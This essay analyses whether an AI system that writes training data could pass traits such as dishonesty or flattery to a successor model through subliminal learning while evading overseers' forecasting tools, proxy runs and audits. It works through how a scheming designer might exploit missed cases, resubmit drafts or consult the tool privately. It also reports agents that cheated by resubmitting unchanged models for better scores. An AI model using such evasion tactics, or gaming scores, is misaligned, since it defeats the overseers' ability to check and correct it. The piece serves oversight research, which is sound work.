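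More recent models have some skill without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose 288 changes to programs that learn tasks such as detecting toxic comments or identifying dog breeds. Five models then predicted the score each change would produce, given the current code, its score and the proposed edit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. Its predictions had an *R*² of 0.49, meaning a straight line relating predictions to results accounted for 49% of the variation. It predicted the direction of change correctly 82% of the time.

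The size of an effect was harder to predict than its direction. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Claude Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2, and the other models predicted even less. An overseer that similarly underestimated effects might correctly expect a dataset to make the successor more deceptive but still approve it because the expected increase was small.

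A forecaster can benefit from choosing among many options even if its forecasts are not very accurate. Under a simple statistical model that Bansal and colleagues describe, picking the idea with the highest forecast achieves on average √*R*² of the gain from picking the best idea, or 70% when *R*² is 0.49. A designer choosing among its own drafts could benefit in the same way if it could forecast unwanted traits this well, but it would also need some idea of what the overseers' tool would miss.

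The designer would benefit from knowing which of its forecasts to trust, but models have done badly at this in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (2026) reports that models predicted experimental results correctly about 20% of the time, regardless of how confident they were. Human experts were right about 5% of the time when they thought a result was unpredictable without the experiment, and about 80% when they thought it was predictable. A designer that judged its own forecasts as badly as these models did could not improve its chances by submitting only the datasets it felt sure about. The study did not cover training runs, though, and models might judge their own forecasts better there.

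### Predicting the course of a run

Forecasting is easier once training has started. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested 11 language models on 682 real training runs, including pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The models saw the first 20% of each run, along with its settings, a description and parts of the code, and predicted how the rest would go.

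Zhao and colleagues compared each forecast with the simplest possible one, which is to repeat the last value observed. For run *i*, let *eᵢ* be the model's average error and *uᵢ* the error from repeating the last value. The skill score is

*S* = 1 − GM(*eᵢ* / *uᵢ*)

where GM is the geometric mean over runs, weighted so that each group of similar runs counts equally. A skill of 0 is no better than repeating the last value, and a skill of 1 is perfect. If repeating the last value gives an error of 0.10 and the model's error is 0.034, the skill is 0.66.

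The best language model scored 0.66 on the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning. The best method that only extended the curve, without using any information about the experiment, scored 0.62. On the noisier rewards of reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13. So most of the skill on loss curves was available from the curve alone, which a designer won't have if it must submit its data before the run.

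In one experiment that comes closer to the designer's position, researchers trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that froze part of the network early in training. The change took effect only after the first 20% of the run, so the forecasters could not see its effect in the curves. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, read a description of the change and correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted the size of the effect fairly well, at 0.098 against a measured 0.116.

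This shows that models can anticipate an effect before it appears in the curves. But all 36 pairs tested the same change with different settings and random seeds, so one correct judgment about that change was enough to get every pair right. It is also not very surprising that freezing part of a network makes it learn less well. The effect of 1,000 ordinary-looking examples on a model's honesty is probably much harder to predict.

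No method reliably identified runs that would later fail. When a failure was 2% of the training budget away, the best language models rated the failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time. When it was 10% away, they did so only 61% to 67% of the time. When the researchers allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general method caught only 41% of the failures. Overseers who watched only the loss or reward could therefore miss trouble until late in a run, and these measures might not change at all even if the model became more or less honest. Unlike the designer, overseers can pause the run and question the partly trained model.

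### What practice and greater capability add

Practice is the clearest difference between experiments where models forecast well and those where they did badly. With practice, GPT-4.1's accuracy on research ideas rose from about 52% to 77%, and a four-billion-parameter model learned to predict some effects of its own fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model on fewer than a thousand past runs, and it became as good as Claude Opus 5 at forecasting loss curves.

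Practice does not always help models predict training outcomes. When predicting rewards, the models Zhao and colleagues trained did no better than repeating the last value, and adding more public runs made them worse. Records of past experiments have to be relevant to the new case, and ones that only seem similar can mislead. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which several past experiments had improved after switching to a variant of a training method. A simple statistical tool predicted another improvement in a system that already used the method, but the change made that system worse. A language model given no records predicted the decline almost exactly.

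Whether more capable models predict better depends on what they have to predict. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the three strongest models had *R*² values of 0.38 to 0.49, compared with 0.13 and 0.18 for two openly available models. More reasoning improved the predictions of only the three strongest. Wen and colleagues found that the older GPT-3.5 gained much less from practice than GPT-4.1, improving from 45.0% to 53.7%. But GPT-3.5 knew less about recent research, so the difference may come partly from knowledge rather than reasoning.

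Self-knowledge shows no such trend so far. Blandfort and Pawar found that frontier models' self-descriptions correlated with their behavior only 0.02 better than smaller models' did, on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison. The uncertainty range was −0.12 to 0.17, so they could have missed a modest improvement. The four-billion-parameter model's success in Qiu's project doesn't establish a trend either, because there was so little to predict with the smaller model.

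Access to records of past experiments can matter more than a model's capability. Wang, Liu and colleagues asked 13 language models to rank proposed changes to the pretraining of a small model. Without records, the rank correlations between predictions and results ranged from −0.36 to 0.62. With records in the prompt, they ranged from 0.64 to 0.90, so the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them. For one model, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation from 0.61 to only 0.65, while adding records at low effort increased it to 0.89.

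These records describe performance, and records of how data changed a model's honesty or willingness to deceive are harder to find. Overseers who test a designer's forecasting skill would need to give it the records it could have seen and let it practice first, because a test by prompting alone could greatly underestimate that skill.

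## Traits that pass through data without anyone predicting them

A designer needs forecasting skill only if it has to predict what its data will do. Subliminal learning is the clearest reason to doubt that it has to. In subliminal learning, a model with some trait writes data unrelated to the trait, and a second model trained on that data develops the trait too. This can happen even if nobody, including the model that wrote the data, expects it.

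### A love of owls in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They gave a language model a trait, such as a love of owls, and asked this *teacher* for something unrelated, such as numbers to continue a short list. They removed any answers visibly connected to owls, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the *student*, on the rest. The student began to prefer owls too. The teacher here corresponds to a designer and the student to a successor.

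The data look harmless. In one example from *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), an owl-loving teacher model received a list ending in 142, 275 and 130 and added 325, 418 and 512. Cloud and colleagues gave such data to an AI judge, and also put large numbers of examples in a model's prompt, but neither method identified the animal. Yet when Hadley and Gultepe trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 30,000 such lists, the copies named the teacher's favorite animal almost every time.

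### Why copying the outputs moves the student toward the teacher

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student having the same weights to begin with. Acquiring the trait shifts the teacher's weights by some amount Δ. If the shift is small, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The student then takes one small training step, *δ*, to reduce the difference. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the form of this step, and with a learning rate of *η* it follows that

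*δ* = *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, so Δ·*δ* = *η*‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

The product Δ·*δ* is positive when the student's step points partly in the direction of the teacher's shift. It equals a squared length times *η*, so it cannot be negative. The student therefore never steps away from the teacher, and it steps partly toward the teacher whenever the trait has changed the outputs that the student copies, whatever those outputs are about.

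Suppose a teacher and a student model start with the same two weights. Learning to love owls raises the teacher's first weight by 0.2 and its second by 0.1. Each model's score for the number 87 rises by 1 per unit of the first weight and 2 per unit of the second, so the teacher's score is now 0.4 higher than the student's. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step toward the teacher's score raises the student's weights by 0.04 and 0.08. Both weights move in the same direction as the teacher's did, although the student was only learning to give 87 a higher score.

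A student that moves toward its teacher may pick up parts of the teacher's shift other than the trait. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that the trait cannot get weaker in the ideal case where the teacher's shift, like the student's, was a single small training step. The paper uses a simple network that recognizes handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs that stand for nothing. The teacher learns to recognize digits, and the student learns only to copy the teacher's extra outputs for images of random noise. The student never trains on a digit, but it can recognize digits afterwards. In a repeat of this experiment in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026), students identified 55% of digits on average, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%, compared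 with 10% for guessing.

The formula covers only one step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora found that copying the teacher and getting better at digits pulled the weights in slightly similar directions on 78% of steps. The cosine between the two directions averaged only 0.0075, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, so even a very weak pull can evidently add up over a run. Transfer can also fail. Zhang and Chen found that students acquired less once the teacher had moved far from the shared starting point, where the approximation behind the formula becomes inaccurate.

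The trait must also affect the data the student copies. In another of Zhang and Chen's experiments, a teacher learned to confuse trousers with sandals while still recognizing digits correctly, and students copied only its outputs for digits. Students with one simple design made the clothing mistake about 41% as often as the teacher, while students with a design specialized for images almost never made it.

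### Does the student need the same weights?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights, and Li and colleagues call shared weights a strict prerequisite in their digit experiment. Hadley and Gultepe argue that language models also need shared weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in one model and 1.3 times as large in another, whereas the noise should have weakened the effect if owls and certain numbers were linked by meaning. They conclude that accidental quirks in the weights connect the animal to the numbers, and that a student with different quirks could not recover the animal from the numbers.

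But they did not test any pairs with different weights, and they acknowledge that noise may not drive the effect in ordinary models. Their experiment is evidence that shared quirks help, though it can't rule out that something else also carries the trait.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested such pairs in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, mostly using Pythia, a family of small, openly available models. Some pairs started pretraining from the same random weights but read the text in a different order, some shared the order but not the starting weights, and some shared neither. The researchers gave teacher models a favorite animal and trained student models on numbers the teachers generated, using many combinations of training settings. They also trained control students on numbers from models without the added preference.

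To decide whether a preference had passed, they counted *exceedances*. An exceedance is a student that gave an animal a higher probability than any control student did for the same pair of teacher and student models. If the highest control gave "dog" a probability of 3%, a student at 3.1% would count. The last column below compares each exceedance with the control that had the same training settings.

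| Teacher and student | Share of runs that were exceedances | Median rise among exceedances |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different random weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different random weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Only the first row meets the condition in the formula. Models pretrained on the same text in different orders end up with different weights, even if they started with the same ones. The formula therefore does not explain the effect in the other rows, but the effect is real. If no preference had passed, exceedances would rarely have made up more than about 2% of the runs in the last row.

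The effect in the last row is usually tiny, though. More than four fifths of the runs were not exceedances, and a rise of 0.8 points is too small for a user to notice. A few runs showed much larger effects, and one reached 61 points. Tang and colleagues also warn that their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that made the students worse at language in general.

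They found a similar gap in a second family, OLMo. Among same-model runs, 86% were exceedances, and the median rise was 9.6 points. For models that started from different random weights and read different text, the figures were 37% and 2.5 points. Shared weights are therefore not necessary, at least in small models, but they make the effect much stronger. This fits Hadley and Gultepe's view that quirks of a particular model carry much of the trait, but not their claim that transfer requires those quirks.

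Findings also conflict on whether the training method matters. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They found no effect when they updated all the weights instead of a small added set, or when they replaced the usual training algorithm with a simpler one. Tang and colleagues made both changes at once in a much smaller model, and the preference still passed. Because the result depends so much on the model and the settings, one failed attempt is weak evidence that a trait will not pass.

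### What a proxy run could miss

Suppose a company builds both the designer and the successor from one model, and the overseers first test the designer's data on a smaller proxy model. The results above suggest that the proxy would understate how strongly the data passes on a trait, though nobody has tested this as a forecast. A copy of the successor's starting checkpoint (the saved weights from which its training will begin) might show a strong trait after training on the data, even when a proxy with different weights shows almost no sign of it.

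The best evidence comes from comparisons in which Tang and colleagues kept the teachers and the numbers they generated the same and changed only the student model. In 70 of 72 comparisons among Pythia models, and in all 15 among OLMo models, students that shared the teacher's weights acquired a stronger preference at every point the researchers checked. But when they paired Pythia models of different sizes, with 160 and 410 million weights, only 18% of runs were exceedances, with a median rise of 1.9 points. Overseers who saw such a result in a small proxy could easily mistake it for noise.

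A proxy from the same family may not be close enough. Among OLMo pairs that differed in their pretraining text, sharing the same random starting weights gave no detectable advantage. Some models are also poor at acquiring traits. A version of Pythia-160M saved partway through pretraining passed preferences to later versions more readily than it picked them up. Data could therefore appear safe when tested on a proxy like that and still affect the successor.

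The inference does not hold for every kind of training. Tang and colleagues also had students write their own text and learn from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Preferences then passed between different models, and students that shared the teacher's weights had no consistent advantage. This training gives the student much more information than a finished dataset does, but the result means that the gap between a proxy and the successor could sometimes be small.

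Training on the data from the successor's own starting checkpoint would avoid the problem of different weights, but for a short fine-tune that means training the successor itself. Tools that examine the starting model's internals before any training could help, but the evidence is mixed. Hadley and Gultepe compared the model's activations on number lists from biased and unbiased teachers and found no trace of the animal. Gradients, which show how training on the lists would change the model, pointed weakly toward the right animal when the researchers had biased the teacher by adding a vector to its activations, but not when they had used written instructions. Even the successes depended on knowing which animals to look for. The activation method in *From Data to Behavior* detected some of the hidden admiration for Ronald Reagan, but its data were ordinary text, which may carry more of a trace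 than lists of numbers do.

### What the designer does not control

Most of the traits in these experiments are favorite animals, colors, trees or cities, and the language models are small, mostly with 8 billion weights or fewer. A preference for one word over another is about the simplest trait a language model can have. Tang and colleagues mention other research on the subliminal transfer of misalignment, but their own results cannot show whether a complicated goal would pass as easily as a preference for owls.

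The designer must also already have the trait, so an honest designer cannot use subliminal learning to make a successor dishonest. But a dishonest designer would not need to understand its dishonesty to pass it on. This avoids part of Salib's objection that an AI system would first have to locate its values among its parameters, because training moves the student's weights toward the teacher's without anyone locating those values.

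But the student may acquire a different trait from the one its teacher had. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), Zhao and Zhong gave teachers a favorite color, city or animal and measured how training a student on their outputs changed the probability of 30 possible answers. They tested 900 combinations of teacher and experimental setting, always with a student that started from the teacher's weights. In 678 of them (75%), another answer, usually a related one, gained more than the teacher's favorite. These gains are relative, which favors answers that start out very rare, but the researchers reached the same conclusion when they compared the final probabilities.

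In one case the teacher's favorite color was vermilion. The student became roughly 50,000 times more likely than a control student to answer "red", but only about 17% more likely to answer "vermilion". If more serious traits transfer the same way, a designer with a particular kind of dishonesty might pass on a cruder or more common kind. That could still be harmful, but it would be little use to a designer that wanted its successor to share its exact goals.

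A designer also could not use the strength of its own trait to predict how much of it would pass on. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers to love bears, using documents that mentioned this preference, and varied how the documents were written. Some groups of teachers ended up liking bears about equally but passed on very different amounts of the preference. In one comparison, the teachers with the strongest preference passed on the least. These tests covered only one animal and one small model, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

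### Accident, or evasion without skill

If an unwanted trait passes in this way and the overseers' tool clears the data, the designer has evaded the forecast by accident. The tool has missed a case even though the designer did the job it was given. Preferences passed from the teachers in Hadley and Gultepe's experiments, whose written instructions told them to let their love of the animal show in their answers. They also passed from Tang and colleagues' teachers, which had no such instructions and had acquired their preferences through fine-tuning.

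A designer that knew about subliminal learning might be able to evade a forecast deliberately. For example, the system writing the car-maintenance data might have a habit of flattering users, want its successor to have it too, and know from published research that traits can pass through unrelated data. It might then write 1,000 accurate answers with no flattery, as the engineers asked. None of these experiments shows that flattery would pass through such answers. If it did, and the designer had submitted the data because it expected this, the evasion would be deliberate, even though the data might be identical to what the designer would have written without a plan.

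This designer does expect that a model trained on its writing will become more like it, especially if the model starts from the designer's own weights. But it can learn this from a single published finding, and it need not be able to tell one dataset from another. If it assigned the same probability of flattery to every dataset it wrote, its AUROC on them would be exactly 0.5. So deliberate evasion requires an expectation about what the data will do, but not necessarily any skill at forecasting individual cases.

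However, the plan is a gamble. The designer would have to be right that it has the habit, and Blandfort and Pawar found that models describe their own tendencies poorly. It would also have to know or guess the successor's starting weights. The habit would have to be the kind of trait that passes through data, and the 1,000 answers would have to carry enough of it. To improve its odds, the designer would have to predict how particular datasets affect the successor.

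A designer that loses nothing when a trait fails to pass to its successor doesn't need to improve the odds that it will. It can do honest work every time, and the trait may still pass. Overseers would therefore learn nothing about this risk from a low score on a test of the designer's forecasting skill. They would learn more by finding out whether the designer has the trait and whether the successor will start from the same weights.

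## Whether overseers keep an advantage

If the designer's data doesn't transmit a trait automatically, the designer has to find data that produces the trait without alerting the overseers. The overseers seem better placed. They can do training runs that the designer can only reason about, question a copy of the designer, respond after it has submitted its data, and test the finished successor. But the designer succeeds if they miss a single case. It also knows that a tool will check its data, while the tool's developers have mostly tested it on data that nobody chose to mislead it. How much each advantage matters depends largely on what the overseers allow the designer to do, especially whether it can run experiments.

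### Experiments in place of predictions

A designer that can write training data but can't train models has to predict what 1,000 question-and-answer pairs will do to a model. If it can also train models, it can test several versions on a copy of the starting model and measure their effects. It then no longer needs an accurate forecast, though some idea of which versions to try first still helps.

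In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems work this way for a good purpose. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten failures, such as deception and flattery, in small openly available models. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a survey of earlier research and a ranking of the methods tried so far, proposed a new method, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted the score for the others to see. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total.

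The agents made progress on all ten failures, and for each one their top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience each had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

This doesn't show that the agents were better at predicting what would work, because their best score was the highest of about 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The comparison shows how much a forecaster loses by having only one attempt. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their final results, which suggests that the quality of the first guess matters little to someone who can keep trying.

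Another experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner is closer to the designer's situation. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, but could not change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, and raised the early version's alignment score in Petri audits to 65%. The released model, which had received all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. An AI system can therefore use trial and error to find data that has a chosen effect on a model more capable than itself.

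Evasion would take more than this, because Claude Sonnet 5 received a score for what it was trying to improve. A designer looking for a case that the overseers' tool misses would need to know both what its data do and what the tool forecasts. It would also be running experiments on a trait that nobody had asked for.

Experiments replace prediction only where they take little time and compute. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so a single test takes a long time. They suggest training forecasters to choose which experiments to run, which would make skill at prediction valuable again. But a designer that can train only small models would still learn something, because the methods that the agents found on small models also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Overseers rely on the same kind of transfer when they use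 proxy runs.

### How much of the research AI systems now do

The idea that overseers can experiment and the designer cannot fits a company where people run all the training. AI companies are moving away from this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes a measure of the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

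Claude "leads" here when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is level 4 on the scale Anthropic used, which comes from the research organization Epoch AI and runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works with no human involved. Claude at least collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, but it had not reached level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

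The 26% figure is a rough guide. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The figure also covers research and development as a whole, so it doesn't show how often Claude writes training data or starts a training run.

An outside assessment followed in November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Claude mainly assisted human researchers, who remained in control, but METR saw "some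 signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon."

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who interprets METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders will find it hard to check these conclusions.

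A designer that runs its own trainings under supervision is therefore a realistic case. The overseers' advantage in experiments also depends on how much computing power they have. Mint reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. According to Business Today, Anthropic considers this a conservative estimate and an imperfect measure of its investment in safety. Still, if AI agents can use most of a company's computing power for their own experiments, they may run far more trainings than the people checking them.

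### What overseers learn from logged experiments

Overseers can also learn from the designer's experiments if they keep records. In the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, an agent had to describe each method before training, including the data and how it had made them. The system froze the description so that the agent could not rewrite it once the result was known. An AI monitor compared the description with the code, and the evaluator scored only methods that passed this check.

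Logs of training experiments contain the dataset, the training recipe and the outcome, which is what a forecaster needs to learn from. Any logged experiment that the designer learns from could therefore also improve the overseers' tool. If the overseers keep the trained models, they can later test them for traits that nobody was looking for at the time.

More records won't improve every tool, though. When Chen and colleagues varied the number of past cases used to fit their decomposed forecaster, its AUROC rose steeply at first but leveled off by about 1,000 cases. Records of new kinds of data, or of more capable models, would probably help more than additional records of the same kind. It also matters who sees the records, because a designer with access to the whole archive learns as much from it as the overseers do.

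### A copy of the designer as forecaster

The overseers can also copy the designer and have the copy forecast what training on the data will do. They can ask it the same question many times and train it on datasets whose effects they already know. This kind of training improved the forecasts of Inkling, an openly available model. Chen and colleagues suggest adding reinforcement learning, since overseers can check each forecast against a real training run.

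Asking the copy where the tool is wrong may be even more useful. In the invented collection of 1,000 datasets, the designer's hunch picked out 30 of the tool's 60 missed cases. If a copy shared this hunch and reported it honestly, the overseers could reject every dataset the copy picked. That would halve the number of missed cases but add 36 false alarms, and the designer could no longer use the hunch to get a dataset past the overseers. This would work even if the designer could out-predict the tool.

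But if the designer aims to get the trait through, its copy may have the same aim and label a dangerous dataset harmless. Training on verified outcomes makes this harder because it penalizes wrong forecasts, but only for datasets the overseers have tested. If the copy could tell tested datasets from untested ones, it could forecast the tested ones accurately and still withhold accurate forecasts for the rest. The overseers could make that more difficult by sometimes training an isolated model on data that both the tool and the copy had cleared, then scoring the copy's forecast against the result.

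Even an honest copy may lack information the designer has. It has the same weights, but it lacks the designer's notes and experimental findings unless the overseers supply them. Practice could also change the copy enough that it no longer makes the same intuitive predictions.

The copy is least useful when the designer doesn't realize that its data are harmful, because a copy can remove the designer's advantage over the overseers but can't supply knowledge that neither side has. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that, even without sabotage, automated research could contain systematic errors that both people and AI agents miss, leaving developers falsely confident that a model is aligned. If the designer, its copy and the tool all fail to see that a dataset is harmful, the overseers will approve it by accident.

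### Tools tested on ordinary data and weaker models

Chen and colleagues found that the probabilities from their decomposed forecaster differed from the observed frequencies by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 11 to 12 for frontier models that forecast from a prompt. If the forecaster gives many datasets a 10% chance of causing a failure, roughly 10% of them should cause one.

This holds for a whole collection, but not necessarily for datasets picked from it. In the invented collection, 7.7% of the datasets that the tool clears would produce the trait (60 of 780). Among the cleared datasets that the designer picks on a hunch, the share is 45% (30 of 66). The tool has not changed, but its average record no longer describes the data it receives.

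Overseers can cause such a selection themselves, even when the designer is honest. Chen and colleagues suggest that a forecaster could help train an AI system to generate data, by rewarding the system for data that the forecaster predicts to be safe. The system would learn to write whatever the forecaster rates as safe, and some of that data might only look safe to the forecaster. Overseers who used a forecaster this way would need a different tool to decide whether to approve the data.

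The overseers could have an AI system play a dishonest designer in an isolated test, to measure how well a tool works on data chosen to defeat it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner mention a field called *AI control*, in which researchers test monitoring methods against simulated misaligned AI systems. The share of cases the tool misses in such a test would probably be a better guide to its performance against a real dishonest designer than an AUROC from ordinary data, though that share would be too low if the simulated designer were less capable than the real one or didn't try as hard.

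The tool must also forecast training outcomes for a successor that may be more capable than any model whose training results the overseers know. Chen and colleagues' forecaster did about as well on the five strongest models as it did on average when they held out models at random, so the test models' greater capability evidently did little harm. However, the five included GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-9B, and the most capable systems of 2026 are well ahead of both, so the forecaster's accuracy on their training outcomes is uncertain.

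Chen, Wen and Kirchner propose training a forecaster on successive generations of models, so that it learns to predict each generation's failures from what developers knew about the previous one. This would at least give the forecaster practice at the task the overseers care about.

A designer that is less capable than the successor also has to extrapolate, as the tool does. If the new model responds to data in unfamiliar ways, the designer's guesses and the tool's forecasts may both be wrong. The designer may still benefit, because a less accurate tool usually misses more cases.

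### One missed case and many attempts

Although the designer needs only one missed case, the tool just has to be right about the datasets the designer submits. A designer who doesn't know where the missed cases are has to rely on repeated attempts, so the overseers' response to each attempt matters a great deal.

Suppose the designer submits datasets at random from the invented collection. In each round there is a 6% chance that its dataset evades the forecast, and a 14% chance that the dataset carries the trait and the tool flags it. Suppose also that the rounds are independent. If a flag only means that the designer has to send something else, its chance of at least one evasion in *n* rounds is

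1 − 0.94ⁿ

Over ten rounds, the designer's chance of success is 46%, almost eight times its chance in a single round, even though it has learned nothing about forecasting.

Now suppose the overseers investigate every flag, and the first correct one ends the process. There is an 80% chance in each round that the designer neither evades the forecast nor gets caught, so its chance of evading before it gets caught is

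0.06 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8ⁿ⁻¹) = 0.3 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

This gives 27% for ten rounds and never more than 30%, however long the designer continues. The limit equals the share of harmful datasets that the tool misses.

| Rounds | A flag has no consequence | The first correct flag ends the process | The designer can see the forecast before submitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| 5 | 27% | 20% | 33% |
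| 10 | 46% | 27% | 55% |
| 30 | 84% | 30% | 91% |

In the last column, the designer can consult the tool privately. It then submits only datasets that the tool clears, and 7.7% of these are missed cases. The designer gains little in a single round, but it is never flagged, so the rule that protected the overseers never takes effect. Overseers can prevent this by treating every use of the tool as a submission, with the same consequences.

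Other feedback also helps the designer. A report naming the suspicious examples reveals much more about how the tool works than a bare rejection does. Results from training the successor are even more informative, because comparing them with the tool's verdicts shows which approved datasets the tool should have flagged. The designer could develop a hunch from those datasets. With the hunch from the earlier example, it would evade the forecast before the first correct flag 81% of the time (30 of 37), instead of 30%.

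Withholding feedback makes it harder for honest designers to improve. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner let their agents share results on a forum, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap between the starting model's score and a perfect score on tests of flattery, compared with 17.1% without the forum. The researchers ran each version only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

To end the process, the overseers must also be able to tell a correct flag from a false alarm, for instance by training an isolated model on the flagged data. If they stopped at any flag, a designer that picked at random would evade the forecast at most 21% of the time. But the tool flags 10% of harmless datasets in this example, so an honest designer that submitted only harmless data would have a 65% chance of being stopped within ten rounds. A correct flag doesn't prove bad intent, since an honest designer can write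 harmful data by accident, but it is a good reason to stop using that designer's data until someone finds the cause.

Real rounds are unlikely to be independent, because a designer's drafts often resemble each other and a tool that flags one will probably flag the next. If every draft received the same result, ten rounds would give the designer no better chance than one.

If the tool's answers vary at random, however, the designer could resubmit the same dataset and hope for a different forecast. Agents did something similar in the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, who identified cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance. One such attempt reached the top three for its failure, and no other kind of cheating did. The researchers caught these attempts by having AI monitors read the agents' records afterwards,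 though they note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A simple precaution for a forecasting tool is to store the forecast for each dataset and give the same answer every time.

### The value of moving last

The overseers act after they have seen the data, so they can choose which tools to use, change the threshold, or run a proxy with new random seeds. A dataset that misleads one tool may not mislead another, so a designer that doesn't know which checks to expect has to find a dataset that gets past all of them.

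The overseers' advantage of moving last shrinks if they are predictable. If they use the same tool with the same threshold for a year, a designer that has learned how the tool behaves is in effect moving after them. Repeated submission has a similar effect, because the designer can revise each draft in response to the overseers' last answer.

The overseers can also change the data before training, but a random change may not help. Chen and colleagues randomly discarded half of 1,000 conversations from the UltraChat collection. Three of the four models they trained showed more misalignment on the multiple-choice questions when trained on the remaining half than when trained on all the data.

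Most importantly, overseers need time to move last, and AI systems may produce work faster than people can review it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a scenario from Anthropic in which people still set the direction of research, but a company of 100 people does the work of 100,000, so each person would be responsible for the work of 1,000.

Anthropic already leaves most of the checking to machines. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system reviewed the agents' work afterwards, flagging about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passing about 50 of them to people. Business Today reports that this system flagged one or two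 transcripts in every thousand, which implies that people received about one in every one to two million. These monitors are meant to catch harmful actions, and they might not flag an agent for writing 1,000 ordinary-looking answers about cars.

Whether oversight can keep up with automated research is an open question. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data cannot answer it, and they propose measures that companies could track. With training data, overseers can at least control the pace, because a run can wait until they finish checking it. They lose this advantage if competition or a deadline pushes them to approve data before they are done.

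### Auditing the finished model

Overseers can still catch a problem after approving the data, by auditing the successor. If the audit found 80% of the traits that the forecast had missed, and its errors were unrelated to the forecast's, the chance of a random dataset getting past both would be 1.2%, compared with 6% for the forecast alone. The errors are probably related, though, because overseers who worry about flattery and deception will look for these in both checks and may overlook the same unfamiliar trait each time. But when an audit does catch a trait that the forecast missed, the overseers learn of an error in their forecasting tool and can correct it before the next run.

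Theoretical work suggests that audits have limits too. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant behavior that no efficient test can find. Their results apply to someone who controls the training process or its random numbers, but not to someone who controls only the data. They think an attempt to plant such behavior through the data alone would probably be detectable.

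An AI system that leads a research task from start to finish may gain this wider control, but a designer that only hands over a dataset doesn't have it. The overseers can keep the designer's control limited by running the successor's training themselves, with their own code and random numbers.
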